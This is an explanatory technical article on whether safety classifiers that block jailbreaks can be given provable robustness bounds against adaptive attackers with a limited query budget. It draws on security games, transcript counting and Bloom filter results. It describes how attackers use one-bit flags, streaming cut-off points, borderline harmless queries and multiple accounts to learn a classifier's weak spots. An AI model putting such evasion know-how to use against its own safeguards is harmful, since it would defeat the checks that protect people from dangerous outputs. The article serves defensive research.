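# Robustness guarantees for AI safety classifiers against adaptive attackers with a limited number of queries

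## What a safety classifier does and what an attacker can see

A safety classifier is a model that reads a prompt, an answer or both and decides whether to block them as harmful. Companies train the large language models behind public chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests for, say, a nerve agent recipe. But people keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get the model to answer anyway, so the companies add classifiers as well. How reliably a classifier stops jailbreaks when the attacker has a limited number of tries, and whether anyone can prove a figure for that, depends on how the classifier works.

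*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety filters such as classifiers, formally defines a jailbreak as successful only when the filter allows the text and the model still produces a harmful answer. A heavy disguise can get a request past the filter but also make the model much worse at answering it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on Claude Opus 4, whose score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one disguise and to 32.3% under another.

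### From a score to a decision

Many safety classifiers are language models that a developer has retrained to output a single number instead of text. This number z, called a logit, can be any real number. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a score between 0 and 1, so that z = 0 becomes 0.5 and z = 3 becomes about 0.95. The developer then picks a threshold, and the classifier flags, or blocks, any text that scores at or above it. The classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless queries that it flags.

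Take an invented service that receives 10,000 harmless prompts and 10 harmful ones in a day:

| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged (of 10) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 10,000) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 5 | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 9 | 500 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 blocks three more harmful prompts, but it also blocks 495 more harmless ones. The tenth harmful prompt scores below 0.2 and probably looks like chemistry homework, so stopping it would mean turning away many real chemistry students. Even at a threshold of 0.5, 50 of the 58 flagged prompts are harmless, because harmless prompts are so much more common. One flag is therefore weak evidence against a user, which is a problem for any plan to close accounts after a few flags.

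*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The prototype put safety first and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site. An improved version had a false positive rate of roughly 1.74%, and a version that covers only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusals Claude already made. To choose thresholds for the chemical weapons version, the team tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks from a test collection while false positives stayed under preset limits. One limit was half a percentage point above the unguarded model's rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public set of real chatbot conversations. The developer therefore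 sets the false positive rate and accepts the resulting catch rate, which is measured on jailbreaks somebody had already collected.

Anthropic still faced this trade-off with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. It deliberately widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of benign and low-risk requests that the classifiers block to be more certain of catching the dangerous ones. Flagged queries typically go to a weaker model instead of being refused. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that an immunologist complained of triggering it with standard cancer terminology. The Understanding AI newsletter article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered it in the first week. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*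 (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. Each such update also changes the classifier that an attacker has been studying, so any bound on the attacker's chances applies to only one version.

### Prompts, answers and exchanges

A developer can put a filter before the model, after it, or alongside it while it writes. The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers used one filter on prompts and a separate one on answers. To train both on artificial examples, the developers wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for permitted and forbidden content (allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, for example), and had a language model write prompts and answers to fit each rule. They then made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.

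The filter on answers has to work before the answer is complete, because users expect to see text as the model writes it. Sharma and colleagues trained their filter to predict, at every token (a word or piece of a word), whether the whole answer would turn out harmful. Once the score passes the threshold, the filter stops the text, but the user can already have read everything up to that point. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 (1.17%) were already harmful when the filter cut them off.

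This design was weak because it filtered prompts and answers separately. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of an answer about "food flavorings", which looks innocent unless one has read the prompt, where the phrase stands for chemical reagents. A filter that reads only the answer cannot detect this substitution. The 2026 successor therefore uses an exchange classifier, which first scores the prompt alone and then scores it together with the answer as the answer is generated. This filtering used about 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model read the answers.

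Cunningham and colleagues got the cost back down by arranging two filters in a row. A linear probe scores every exchange. It is little more than a weighted sum of the numbers that the guarded model computes internally while it writes, so it costs almost nothing. If the probe's score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes on to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

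The probe's threshold can be low because it only sends suspicious exchanges on for a second check and doesn't refuse anyone itself. In a month-long run on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent on about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05%. For every million exchanges, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 flags. Those 500 include correct flags, so the number of harmless exchanges flagged is lower.

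An exchange that stays under the probe's first threshold never reaches the second classifier, however good that classifier is. A bound for the whole system therefore has to cover the probe at its own threshold as well as the combined score. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the probe with a separate classifier helps because their errors are less similar than those of two separate classifiers, but they tested this on a collection of existing attacks.

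Some monitoring does not block answers. Since June 2026, Claude has also labelled conversations for safety after answering, as Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes. The labels go to reviewers, not to the user. On Fable 5, they pick out 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier marks as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a reported false positive rate of 1%. The labels come too late to stop the answer just given, but they may help against a person who keeps coming back.

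### What comes back to the attacker

The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With the most access, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can calculate how any change to the input would affect the result. With less access, the attacker sends queries and receives scores, which help guide the next attempt by showing whether a failed one came close. With the least access, the attacker sees only the final output, which for a classifier is a single bit, flagged or not flagged.

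One bit per query has been enough to attack image classifiers. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced a class of attack that needs only the model's final decision, and tested it successfully on standard image models. *Blacklight* (2020), a proposal for detecting such attacks, reported that the number of queries needed varies greatly with how much the target reveals, and that even the most efficient attacks of the time took thousands of queries to produce one misclassified image. A service can restrict an attacker who sends that many. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023), for example, assumes a security system that logs its users' queries and can slow an attacker down or cut off access. The query budget, q, is the largest number of queries the attacker may send.

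Real services fall between these cases. When a streaming filter cuts off an answer, the user can see where it stopped, which reveals more than a yes or no would. A user who sees a switch to a weaker model also learns that something triggered the filter. Anthropic originally planned to hide this signal for requests about building frontier language models, so Fable 5 would have given worse answers without any notice. Researchers objected that honest users wouldn't know what they were getting, and by the evening after the launch the company had promised to make the switch visible. Hiding it would have made an attacker's work harder, but wrongly flagged users need to see the switch in order to complain.

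Testers often get more feedback than a real attacker would. In a public trial that Anthropic ran in February 2025, participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count as harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that a real attacker without expertise could learn this only by trying to follow the instructions. An attacker can learn from the classifier's one-bit feedback whether an answer got past the filter, but not whether the answer is any good.

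### Fixed lists and adaptive search

The simplest way to test a classifier is to run a fixed list of known jailbreaks against it and count how many get through. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, knows how the defence works and chooses each query based on the answers to earlier ones. Nasr and colleagues take the assumption that the attacker knows the defence from ordinary computer security, where a defence is considered weak if it depends on keeping its design secret.

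A guessing game shows how much adaptation can help. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and, for each number you name, tells you whether theirs is larger. If you choose each question after hearing the last answer, ten questions are always enough, because each one can halve the remaining candidates. If you have to write down all ten questions beforehand, even the best list still leaves about 90 candidates. Each answer is a single bit in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from using earlier answers to choose later questions.

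For language models, the gap between fixed and adaptive tests is large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the two on defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. Defences that let through few attacks from a fixed list failed in up to 50% of cases when the attacks could adapt. The comparison used a subset of cases already known to be vulnerable, so the 50% figure does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims, a view common among researchers.

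### One lucky prompt and a universal jailbreak

A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues designed their defence specifically against universal jailbreaks because these can do more damage than a prompt that gets only one answer. They reason that an untrained person trying to carry out a dangerous process needs detailed help at many steps and cannot check whether it is correct, so one good answer would not be enough.

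Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of N steps, all of which must succeed. Each step succeeds with probability 0.95 with detailed help, 0.5 with help that is half as detailed, and 0.05 with less than that. An unguarded model gives detailed help throughout, so a 50-step process succeeds with probability 0.95^50, or about 7.7%. Based on their most successful tester's results, they assume the guarded model gives detailed help 60% of the time and half-detailed help otherwise. The average probability per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and 0.77^50 is about two in a million. They simulate the process instead of multiplying averages, and report a median reduction by a factor of about 100,000. A universal jailbreak returns the attacker's probability of success to 7.7%.

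The model treats steps as independent and equally hard, and is meant only as an illustration. Real novices can ask follow-up questions and recover from a mistake, which would shrink the gap, so the direction of the result is easier to believe than its size.

The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on whether one attack works for many questions. Suppose it takes 1,000 queries to find a prompt that works for one question. Fifty questions then take 50,000 queries if each needs its own search, but a universal jailbreak needs only one search, and whoever finds it can share it. Anyone stating a robustness bound therefore has to specify what counts as a successful attack. Cunningham and colleagues record a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack gets answers to more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and they count a universal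 jailbreak only when it gets answers to all eight. Because an attack can meet the first criterion but not the second, a probability of success means little unless the criterion is stated.

### From failed attacks to a guarantee

Paid testers spent two months on the 2025 prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but participants in the public trial that February found one within a week. These results are consistent because a test shows only whether particular people, with particular ideas and a certain amount of time, got through. The next attacker may have an idea that none of them had. Nasr and colleagues note that cryptographers instead define security against all possible attackers within a stated limit on computation. For a safety classifier, the natural limit is the number of queries, so the guarantee would be that no attacker allowed q queries gets past it with probability greater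 than p. Can anyone prove this for attacks nobody has tried, and for what values of q and p?

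## Defining the attacker's advantage under a query budget

To prove that a system is secure, cryptographers define a game between the system and an attacker, then prove a limit on how often any attacker can win. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI systems, partly because there is no shared formal basis for comparing existing proposals to restrict them. A game for safety classifiers must specify what the attacker knows and what counts as a win, and small changes to these rules can change the result a hundredfold.

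### The game

1. The defender chooses a design, which the attacker knows, and draws some secrets at random. These might be the sample of training examples and the random seeds for training.
2. The attacker sends a query, sees the answer, picks the next query in the light of it, and continues for up to q queries.
3. The attacker wins if at least one query gets harmful content past the filter.

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) study a similar game in which the attacker knows the task, the correct label of every input and the learning algorithm, but not the training sample or the random bits. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) has the same order of moves, with the defender committing to a design once and then facing an attacker who updates their beliefs after every answer.

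Let P_q be the highest probability of winning that any attacker can reach with q queries. The blind success probability, p0, is the chance that the best single attempt, chosen without queries, gets past the classifier. The attacker's advantage is the difference:

Adv_q = P_q − p0

Both probabilities are taken over the defender's secrets and any fresh randomness the defence uses for each query. To guarantee that an attacker with q queries succeeds with probability at most p, a defender has to bound both p0 and the advantage, because P_q is their sum.

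A hypothetical filter blocks every harmful prompt except those in one of 1,000 possible disguises, which a random seed selected during training. The attacker knows everything except the seed. A blind attempt succeeds with probability p0 = 0.1%. With 100 queries, the attacker can try 100 disguises and succeeds with probability 10%, so the advantage is 9.9 percentage points.

### Winning during the queries or afterwards

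In some versions of the game, the queries are only practice, and the attacker wins only if a final attempt with an untried disguise succeeds. If only one of 1,000 disguises gets past the filter, 100 practice queries find it with probability 10%. The attacker then loses, because that disguise can't be reused and no other works. Otherwise, 900 disguises remain, and the final attempt picks the right one with probability 1/900. The overall chance of success is 0.9 × 1/900 = 0.1%, the same as for a blind attempt. The attacker's advantage against this filter is therefore zero, compared with 9.9 percentage points when a successful query counts as a win.

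The ban on repeats makes sense where an attack works only once, for example because the system corrects each mistake immediately. A jailbreak usually keeps working until the developer notices and retrains the classifier, and a single harmful answer may be all the attacker wants. For a safety classifier, it is therefore better to count wins that occur during the queries.

A guarantee about final attempts is still useful because every query is a final attempt relative to the queries before it. If a new attempt succeeds with probability at most p after any number of queries smaller than q, then the probability that at least one of q queries succeeds is at most q × p. For the disguises, this gives 100 × 0.1% = 10%, which is correct.

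*Bet-or-Pass* (Naor and Oved, 2022) identifies a gap in the final-attempt rule, which forces the attacker to make an attempt even when the queries have revealed nothing useful. Suppose a blind attempt works 1% of the time, and an attacker's queries reveal a certain success in 1% of cases and nothing useful in the rest. The attacker's average success rate is still 1%, so the advantage is zero. But an attacker who targets 500 separate services this way will find about five where success is certain and can leave the rest alone. Naor and Oved therefore let the attacker pass. If ε is the permitted failure rate, a correct bet scores 1/ε, a wrong bet loses 1/(1 − ε) and a pass scores zero. Guessing at random with success rate ε then scores zero on average. With ε = 0.01, the attacker in the example averages 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the defence fails.

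In *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025), Lotan and Naor describe this as the strongest guarantee they can currently imagine. It matters for safety classifiers because a failed attempt can be flagged, and flags can lead to the attacker's account being closed. An attacker who can tell in advance which attempts will work can avoid the risk of being flagged.

### One target or a universal jailbreak

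*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) models an attacker who wants methods that generalise across prompts, tasks and models. To reflect this, the third rule of the game could require one attack to work on most of a list of harmful requests. A bound for a single request implies a fairly similar bound for the list. As described earlier, Cunningham and colleagues count a serious vulnerability when one attack works on more than five of eight test questions. Suppose that, for each question, the attack found with q queries works with probability at most p. The expected number of questions it works on is then at most 8p. If it works on six or more with probability r, that expected number is also at least 6r, so r is at most 8p/6, or about 1.33p.

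A bound on universal jailbreaks does not protect against attacks that each work on only one question. A filter could let through a different disguise for each of the eight questions, and a patient attacker would then get all eight answers. The probability of getting at least one answer can also be as high as 8p, because the attacker has eight chances. Whether one answer counts as a failure depends on the harm. It may be enough for a simple recipe, but probably not for the fifty-step process described earlier.

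### Computing power and the baseline

Głuch and Urbanke limit the attacker's queries but not its computing power. A bound of this kind depends only on what the classifier's answers reveal, so it still holds if attackers get faster computers or better search methods. If the defender assumes that the attacker has ordinary computers, a guarantee can cover far more queries, but it usually depends on an unproven assumption that some mathematical problem is hard to solve.

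Głuch and Urbanke measure an attacker's success relative to the error that an attacker with complete knowledge of the classifier could cause. Their query complexity is the number of queries an attacker needs to reach half of that error, with probability at least 0.99 over the training samples. If complete knowledge would let an attacker exploit 4% of inputs, the target is 2%. This relative measure is useful for comparing learning algorithms, but a filter that an informed attacker can exploit on most inputs can have the same query complexity as one that is exploitable on very few. They acknowledge that measuring the error in absolute terms is also a valid choice.

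For a harmful recipe, the obvious comparison is what a person could find with a search engine. Suppose a search finds the recipe with probability 30%, and q queries get the recipe past the classifier with probability 10%, independently of the search. Someone who tries both succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37%, so access to the model adds seven points. If p0 is 1%, the attacker's advantage is 10% − 1%, or nine points. The seven points measure how much the model contributes to the harm, which a government needs to know when deciding whether the model is dangerous. The nine points measure how much the queries help against the classifier, which an engineer needs to know when deciding how many queries to allow.

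### Certificates, test scores and forecasts

A certificate is a proof that a defence behaves correctly on every input in a stated set. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) defines robustness using such sets. Each input has a set of permitted variants, such as everything within a distance r, and the classifier must label all of them correctly. The largest change that a certificate covers is its certified radius. Within that radius no number of queries helps the attacker, but outside it the certificate gives no guarantee. For example, a proof that covers the replacement of any three tokens in a prompt does not apply to the same request in completely different words. If a certificate covered every harmful prompt an attacker could write, P_q would be zero for every q.

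An attack success rate on a test set is easier to get and easier to misread. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, used prompts that were already public and assumed an attacker who does not know which defence is in place. This suits its purpose, because a defence that fails against standard attacks is unlikely to withstand attackers who adapt. Any real attacker could also send the test prompts, so a prompt that gets through shows that P_q is large. But P_q may still be large if all of them fail, because the best attacker may have a better attack.

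A risk forecast estimates how likely someone is to cause harm within, say, a year, so it depends on how many people try and how skilled they are. P_q describes only one attacker with one budget. If 500 attackers each independently succeed with probability 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. Attackers who share what they learn are better described as a single attacker with 500 times the budget. A filter with a high P_q could still have a low forecast risk because hardly anyone wants to attack it.

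### Two awkward filters

A filter that blocks everything gets a perfect score in the game because no attack gets past it. Villa and colleagues give the example of a very secure assistant that, when asked about your next meeting, says it is the one after your current meeting. They therefore define a second game, called completeness, which has no attacker and tests whether the system works properly for ordinary users. For a safety classifier, this corresponds to a limit on the false positive rate. The limits on P_q and on the false positive rate must hold for the same version at the same threshold. Otherwise, a developer could report a low P_q from a strict setting and a low false positive rate from a lenient one.

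If a filter has a single fixed flaw that the attacker already knows, a blind attempt always succeeds, so p0 and P_q are both 1 and the advantage is zero. Reporting only the advantage would make this useless filter look perfect. Głuch and Urbanke explain that their attacker must not know the training sample because, if the learning algorithm involves no other randomness, an attacker who knew the sample could reproduce the classifier and would need no queries.

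P_q is a maximum over all possible attackers, including one who happens to begin with a prompt that works. If nothing in the game were random, p0 would therefore be 1 for any classifier with a flaw, even a flaw nobody has found yet. The definition gives a sensible answer only if we treat the classifier as a random draw from all those that training could have produced. A bound of 1% on p0 then means that any particular prompt gets past at most 1% of these possible classifiers. It does not mean that the classifier in use has no flaws. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak for that classifier, its p0 becomes 1 for everyone who reads it, and the earlier bound no longer applies.

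### A solved case: filters for set membership

The best-developed guarantee of this kind is for Bloom filters, which are much simpler than safety classifiers. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set, such as a list of approved email addresses. It accepts every address on the list, but to save memory it also accepts each unlisted address with probability at most ε. Computer scientists call these errors false positives. That term means the opposite mistake for a safety classifier, so "false match" is clearer here.

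The usual analysis of a Bloom filter fixes an address first and then calculates the probability of a false match over the filter's random choices. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, asked whether the bound on this probability still holds when an attacker can choose addresses after seeing earlier answers. In their example, a spammer opens email accounts and checks whether messages from each reach the spammer's own inbox. After a few queries, the spammer may be able to predict many other addresses that the filter will accept.

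In their game, the attacker chooses a set of size n, sends t adaptive queries, and then names an item that is outside the set and has not been queried. The filter is (n, t, ε)-resilient if this item is a false match with probability at most ε. Their t is the query budget q, and only the final item decides whether the attacker wins. The rule against repeating a query fits another of their examples, a web cache that stores a page after its first false match so that the same page cannot cause another.

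Naor and Yogev proved that almost any Bloom filter can meet this definition with very little extra memory. Before the filter looks up an item, the defender passes it through a pseudorandom permutation, a scrambling function with a secret key whose results look random to anyone without the key. The filter therefore receives an effectively random item whatever the attacker chooses, so earlier answers don't help the attacker choose the next one. The false match rate stays at ε plus a negligible amount, provided the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial in the key length and set size. The only extra memory is the key, which is typically 128 bits, while recording a million addresses with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 takes at least about 10 million bits. Their test implementation ran about 20 to 40% slower than the fastest alternative.

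This works only against attackers with limited computing power, and it needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Computer scientists widely believe that one-way functions exist, but no one has proved it. Naor and Yogev showed that they are necessary, because without them an efficient attacker can defeat every Bloom filter that saves a worthwhile amount of memory. The attacker sends random items and looks for memory contents that would have produced the same answers. With enough answers, any contents that fit will agree with the real filter on nearly every item, so the attacker can search those contents for a false match without sending another query. For a filter whose memory stays the same between queries, the number of queries needed is proportional to m/ε, where m is the memory in bits and is as small as ε allows. For the million addresses, that is about 10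 billion queries, ignoring a constant factor.

An attacker with unlimited computing power can carry out this search whether or not one-way functions exist, so no filter of this kind can withstand an unlimited number of queries from such an attacker. Naor and Yogev constructed a filter that withstands such an attacker for a fixed budget of t queries. It uses memory proportional to n·log(1/ε) + t, so it must be larger to withstand more queries.

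Whether a filter counts as robust also depends on the rules for winning. Tirmazi (2025), in another paper called *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters*, proved that in all practical cases the standard Bloom filter with a keyed pseudorandom function in front fails the test in which the attacker may pass. To meet that test, Naor and Oved had to modify a different construction from the 2014 paper.

Very little of this carries over to safety classifiers. In the email game, anyone with the list can judge the outcome perfectly by checking whether an address is on it. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a collection of jailbreak tests, writes its safety policy as a function that returns 1 for an answer that breaks the rules and 0 otherwise, and Villa and colleagues likewise assume a rule φ that decides whether a result is helpful and harmless. This notation is useful for stating theorems, but nobody knows how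 to write the function down. Villa and colleagues accept that neither the correctness nor the usefulness of an answer has an algorithmic definition in systems with many purposes. If another language model judges the answers, the theorem covers only what that model classifies as harmful, so an attacker who gets a dangerous answer that the model classifies as harmless counts as having lost.

The scrambling trick has a different problem when applied to safety classifiers. A Bloom filter does not use the meaning of an address, so the defender can replace the address with random-looking bits. A safety classifier has to recognise new requests by their resemblance to others, and scrambling a prompt destroys that resemblance. The attacker relies on the same resemblance when using one answer to choose the next query, so it is hard to see how a defender could remove it for the attacker alone. Tirmazi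 describes "learned" Bloom filters, which put a machine-learning model in front of an ordinary filter and have security proofs. But these also store an exact set, and harmful requests do not come as a finite list.

### From one query to many

Some defences draw new randomness for every query. For example, smoothing defences randomly alter a prompt before checking it. A simple rule that needs no secret key applies to any defence that draws new randomness this way, assuming that every harmful input gets past the defence with probability at most e and that the randomness for each query is independent of everything before it.

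The first query fails with probability at least 1 − e. The attacker then uses the answer to choose a second query. Whatever they choose, it is still one of the inputs that the assumption covers, and the new randomness has nothing to do with the first answer, so the second query also fails with probability at least 1 − e. By the same reasoning, all q queries fail with probability at least (1 − e)^q, which gives

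P_q ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^q ≤ q·e

The last step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. With e at 1 in 10,000, the two bounds are:

| Queries (q) | 1 − (1 − e)^q | q·e |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 100% |

To keep an attacker with 1,000 queries below a 1% chance of success, the defender needs e to be about 1 in 100,000. Adapting to earlier responses doesn't help the attacker here, because an attacker who knows the design can work out the weakest input in advance and does best by sending it repeatedly.

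Most classifiers, however, use the same weights for every query. In the disguise example, each disguise gets through with probability 1 in 1,000 over the choice of seed, but the seed never changes. Trying all 1,000 succeeds with certainty, while the formula for fresh randomness gives only 63.2%. The looser bound q·e still holds, because every answer is "flagged" until the attacker wins. The attacker could have written out the whole list of queries beforehand, so the success probabilities add up to at most q·e, as they do for any fixed list. Naor and Yogev use a similar argument to show that any Bloom filter can withstand a number of queries well below 1/ε.

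Harmless queries can break even this bound. Suppose the disguises are numbered from 1 to 1,000, and the seed also affects how the classifier treats certain homework questions, so that each flag or pass reveals whether the open disguise's number is higher than a value the attacker picks. As in the guessing game, ten of these questions are enough to identify the open disguise, so the eleventh query is certain to succeed, although q·e is only 1.1%. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) describes the same contrast in general terms, where an attacker needs roughly 1/ε queries if the answers reveal almost nothing about what will succeed, but only about log(1/ε) if each answer leaks even a small fixed number of bits. A defender with a fixed classifier therefore needs to bound how much the answers reveal, for instance by counting the possible transcripts.

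In the bound 1 − (1 − e)^q, e is the largest failure probability for any input, so an average failure rate measured on test prompts cannot replace it. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 harmful prompts and one gets through. Every prompt may have had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through on each attempt, or one prompt may always work while the other 9,999 never do. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, and the test result may well be too. But in the second case e is 1, so the bound equals 1 from the first query onwards. An attacker has no reason to pick prompts at random from the developer's collection, and will send the one that works.

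The rule requires the worst case over all inputs, including prompts nobody has written yet. Ashtiani and colleagues point out that this is much harder to measure than accuracy. One query shows whether a classifier gets a given example right, but finding out whether some permitted change to that example would fool it may take many more. For some quite simple families of classifiers, no finite number of queries is enough to certify robustness.

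## How much an attacker can learn from a fixed number of answers

Each answer from a classifier with fixed weights reveals a little about it. Everything an attacker learns from q queries is in the transcript, the full sequence of answers, so the number of possible transcripts limits how much the queries can help. With one-bit feedback there are at most 2^q transcripts, which gives a bound that covers every attack, including those not yet invented.

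### Counting transcripts

Suppose the attacker sends q queries and then makes one final attempt. A strategy is a rule that chooses each query based on the answers so far. The first query is always the same, the second is one of two, depending on the first answer, the third is one of four, and so on. There are at most 2^q possible sequences of q answers, so the strategy can lead to at most 2^q different final attempts.

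The attacker could write all of these attempts down before sending anything. Each one would then be an attempt chosen without queries, so it gets past the classifier with probability at most p0, the blind success probability. The attacker can succeed only if at least one attempt on the list works, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the individual probabilities:

P(final attempt succeeds) ≤ 2^q · p0

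Randomizing doesn't help the attacker, because a randomized strategy is an average of deterministic ones and can't beat the best of them. If wins during the queries count as well, the list must include every query the strategy might send. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(q−1) = 2^q − 1 of these, so P_q is at most (2^q − 1) · p0, which is nearly the same bound.

For some classifiers the bound is exact. In the earlier example with 1,000 numbered disguises, p0 is 1 in 1,000, and an attacker can use nine harmless questions to sort the disguises into 512 groups. The attacker then tries one disguise from the group that matches the answers. This succeeds for 512 of the 1,000 possible secrets, or 51.2%, which equals the bound of 2^9 × 0.001. A better bound would therefore have to use some fact about the particular classifier.

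Each extra answer doubles the bound. If p0 is 2^-40, or about one in a trillion, the results are:

| Queries | Bound on success |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in a billion |
| 20 | about 1 in a million |
| 30 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 39 | 1 in 2 |
| 40 | 1, so no guarantee |

Even if an attacker's chance of success before any queries, p0, is one in a trillion, this argument guarantees safety against 20 queries but not against 40. To keep an attacker with 1,000 queries below a 1% chance of success by this argument alone, p0 would have to be about 10^-303.

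The margin shrinks faster when each answer carries more than one bit. Suppose a streaming filter can cut off an answer at any of 500 tokens, and the user sees where it stopped. Each query has 501 possible results, counting an uninterrupted answer. After four queries the bound on the next attempt is 501^4 × 2^-40, or about 6%, and after five it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

### Closing the account after a few flags

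Most transcripts contain many flags, and a service can rule those out by closing accounts. Suppose the attacker may send 1,000 queries, but the account closes at the third flag. Since each answer is either a flag or a pass, the positions of the flags describe the whole transcript. There is one transcript with no flags, and there are 1,000 with one, 499,500 with two and 166,167,000 with three. That makes 166,667,501 transcripts, compared with 2^1000, a number of 302 digits. With p0 at 2^-40, the bound is

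166,667,501 × 2^-40 ≈ 0.00015

or about 1 in 6,600. In general, if the account closes at flag number b, the number of transcripts is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, b). For large q this grows roughly like q^b/b!, which is much slower than 2^q. With b = 3, the bound becomes empty only at nearly 19,000 queries.

But the bound is very sensitive to b. If the account closes at the fourth flag instead of the third, the bound for 1,000 queries rises to 3.8%, and if it closes at the fifth, the bound gives no guarantee. An attacker with two accounts can use what one learns to guide the other, so the number of possible transcripts for one account is multiplied by the number for the other. The bound then gives no guarantee even if each account closes at its third flag. Honest users also collect flags. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and independent flags, about 8%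 of people who send 1,000 harmless queries would reach a third flag and lose their accounts. Whether a service can enforce such a rule is a separate question.

### When every query that gets through is a win

The bound is much lower for an attacker who sends only clearly harmful requests, so that any unflagged query is a success. As with the fixed set of disguises, this attacker sees only flags until they succeed, so adapting to the answers doesn't help and the bound is q · p0. With p0 at 2^-40, an attacker with 1,000 queries has at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of success. If the account closes at the third flag, they get only three attempts.

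The difference between q · p0 and 2^q · p0 comes entirely from queries that can pass without being wins, such as homework questions or vague fragments of a request. A defender can't forbid harmless queries, but an attacker learns nothing about which version of the classifier is in use from a question that every possible version would pass. The attacker needs borderline questions on which the versions disagree. If the classifier's secret affected only its treatment of clearly harmful text, the bound would stay near q · p0. Nobody knows how to train such a classifier, because training changes a model's judgement of harmless and harmful text together.

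### The same bound for trained classifiers

Głuch and Urbanke proved a version of the counting bound for classifiers that learn from examples. Their attacker has to produce a rule for altering inputs, which may move each input by at most a set distance. The rule succeeds if it reaches the target described earlier, half of the errors possible with complete knowledge. Let κ be the attacker's permitted probability of failure, and let p be the probability that the best rule chosen without queries succeeds, taken over the training sample and any random bits used in training. Their Theorem 1 shows that the attacker needs at least

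q ≥ log2((1 − κ)/p)

queries. Rearranged, this is 1 − κ ≤ 2^q · p, the bound derived above with p in place of p0. Their proof also draws the strategy as a branching tree, with a query at each fork and a finished rule at each end. They then use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, to show that a short tree can't have enough ends.

Głuch and Urbanke worked out two cases. One is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The inputs lie on two parallel lines, one for each label, with about m training examples on each. Random gaps between the examples create weak spots, and an attacker who finds a gap in one stretch of a line learns almost nothing about gaps far away. To exploit most of the weak spots, the attacker has to find them one by one, and Głuch and Urbanke proved that this takes a number of queries at least proportional to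 m.

For comparison, they consider a classifier that separates the same two groups with a straight line. The attacker can find two points on that line with two binary searches, so the number of queries doesn't grow with m. Both classifiers can be accurate on ordinary inputs, but the attacker has to discover many more independent details about the nearest-neighbour classifier.

The result for nearest neighbours is weaker than it looks against an attacker who wants only one success, which is the kind a safety classifier usually faces. Under the theorem, an attack succeeds only if it achieves a fixed share of all the errors that complete knowledge would allow. An attacker looking for a single weak spot can check one short stretch after another until a suitable gap turns up, and the expected number of checks depends on how common gaps are, not on the length of the lines. In terms of the counting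 bound, an attacker guessing blindly may have a substantial chance of hitting one gap even though the chance of hitting most of them is tiny.

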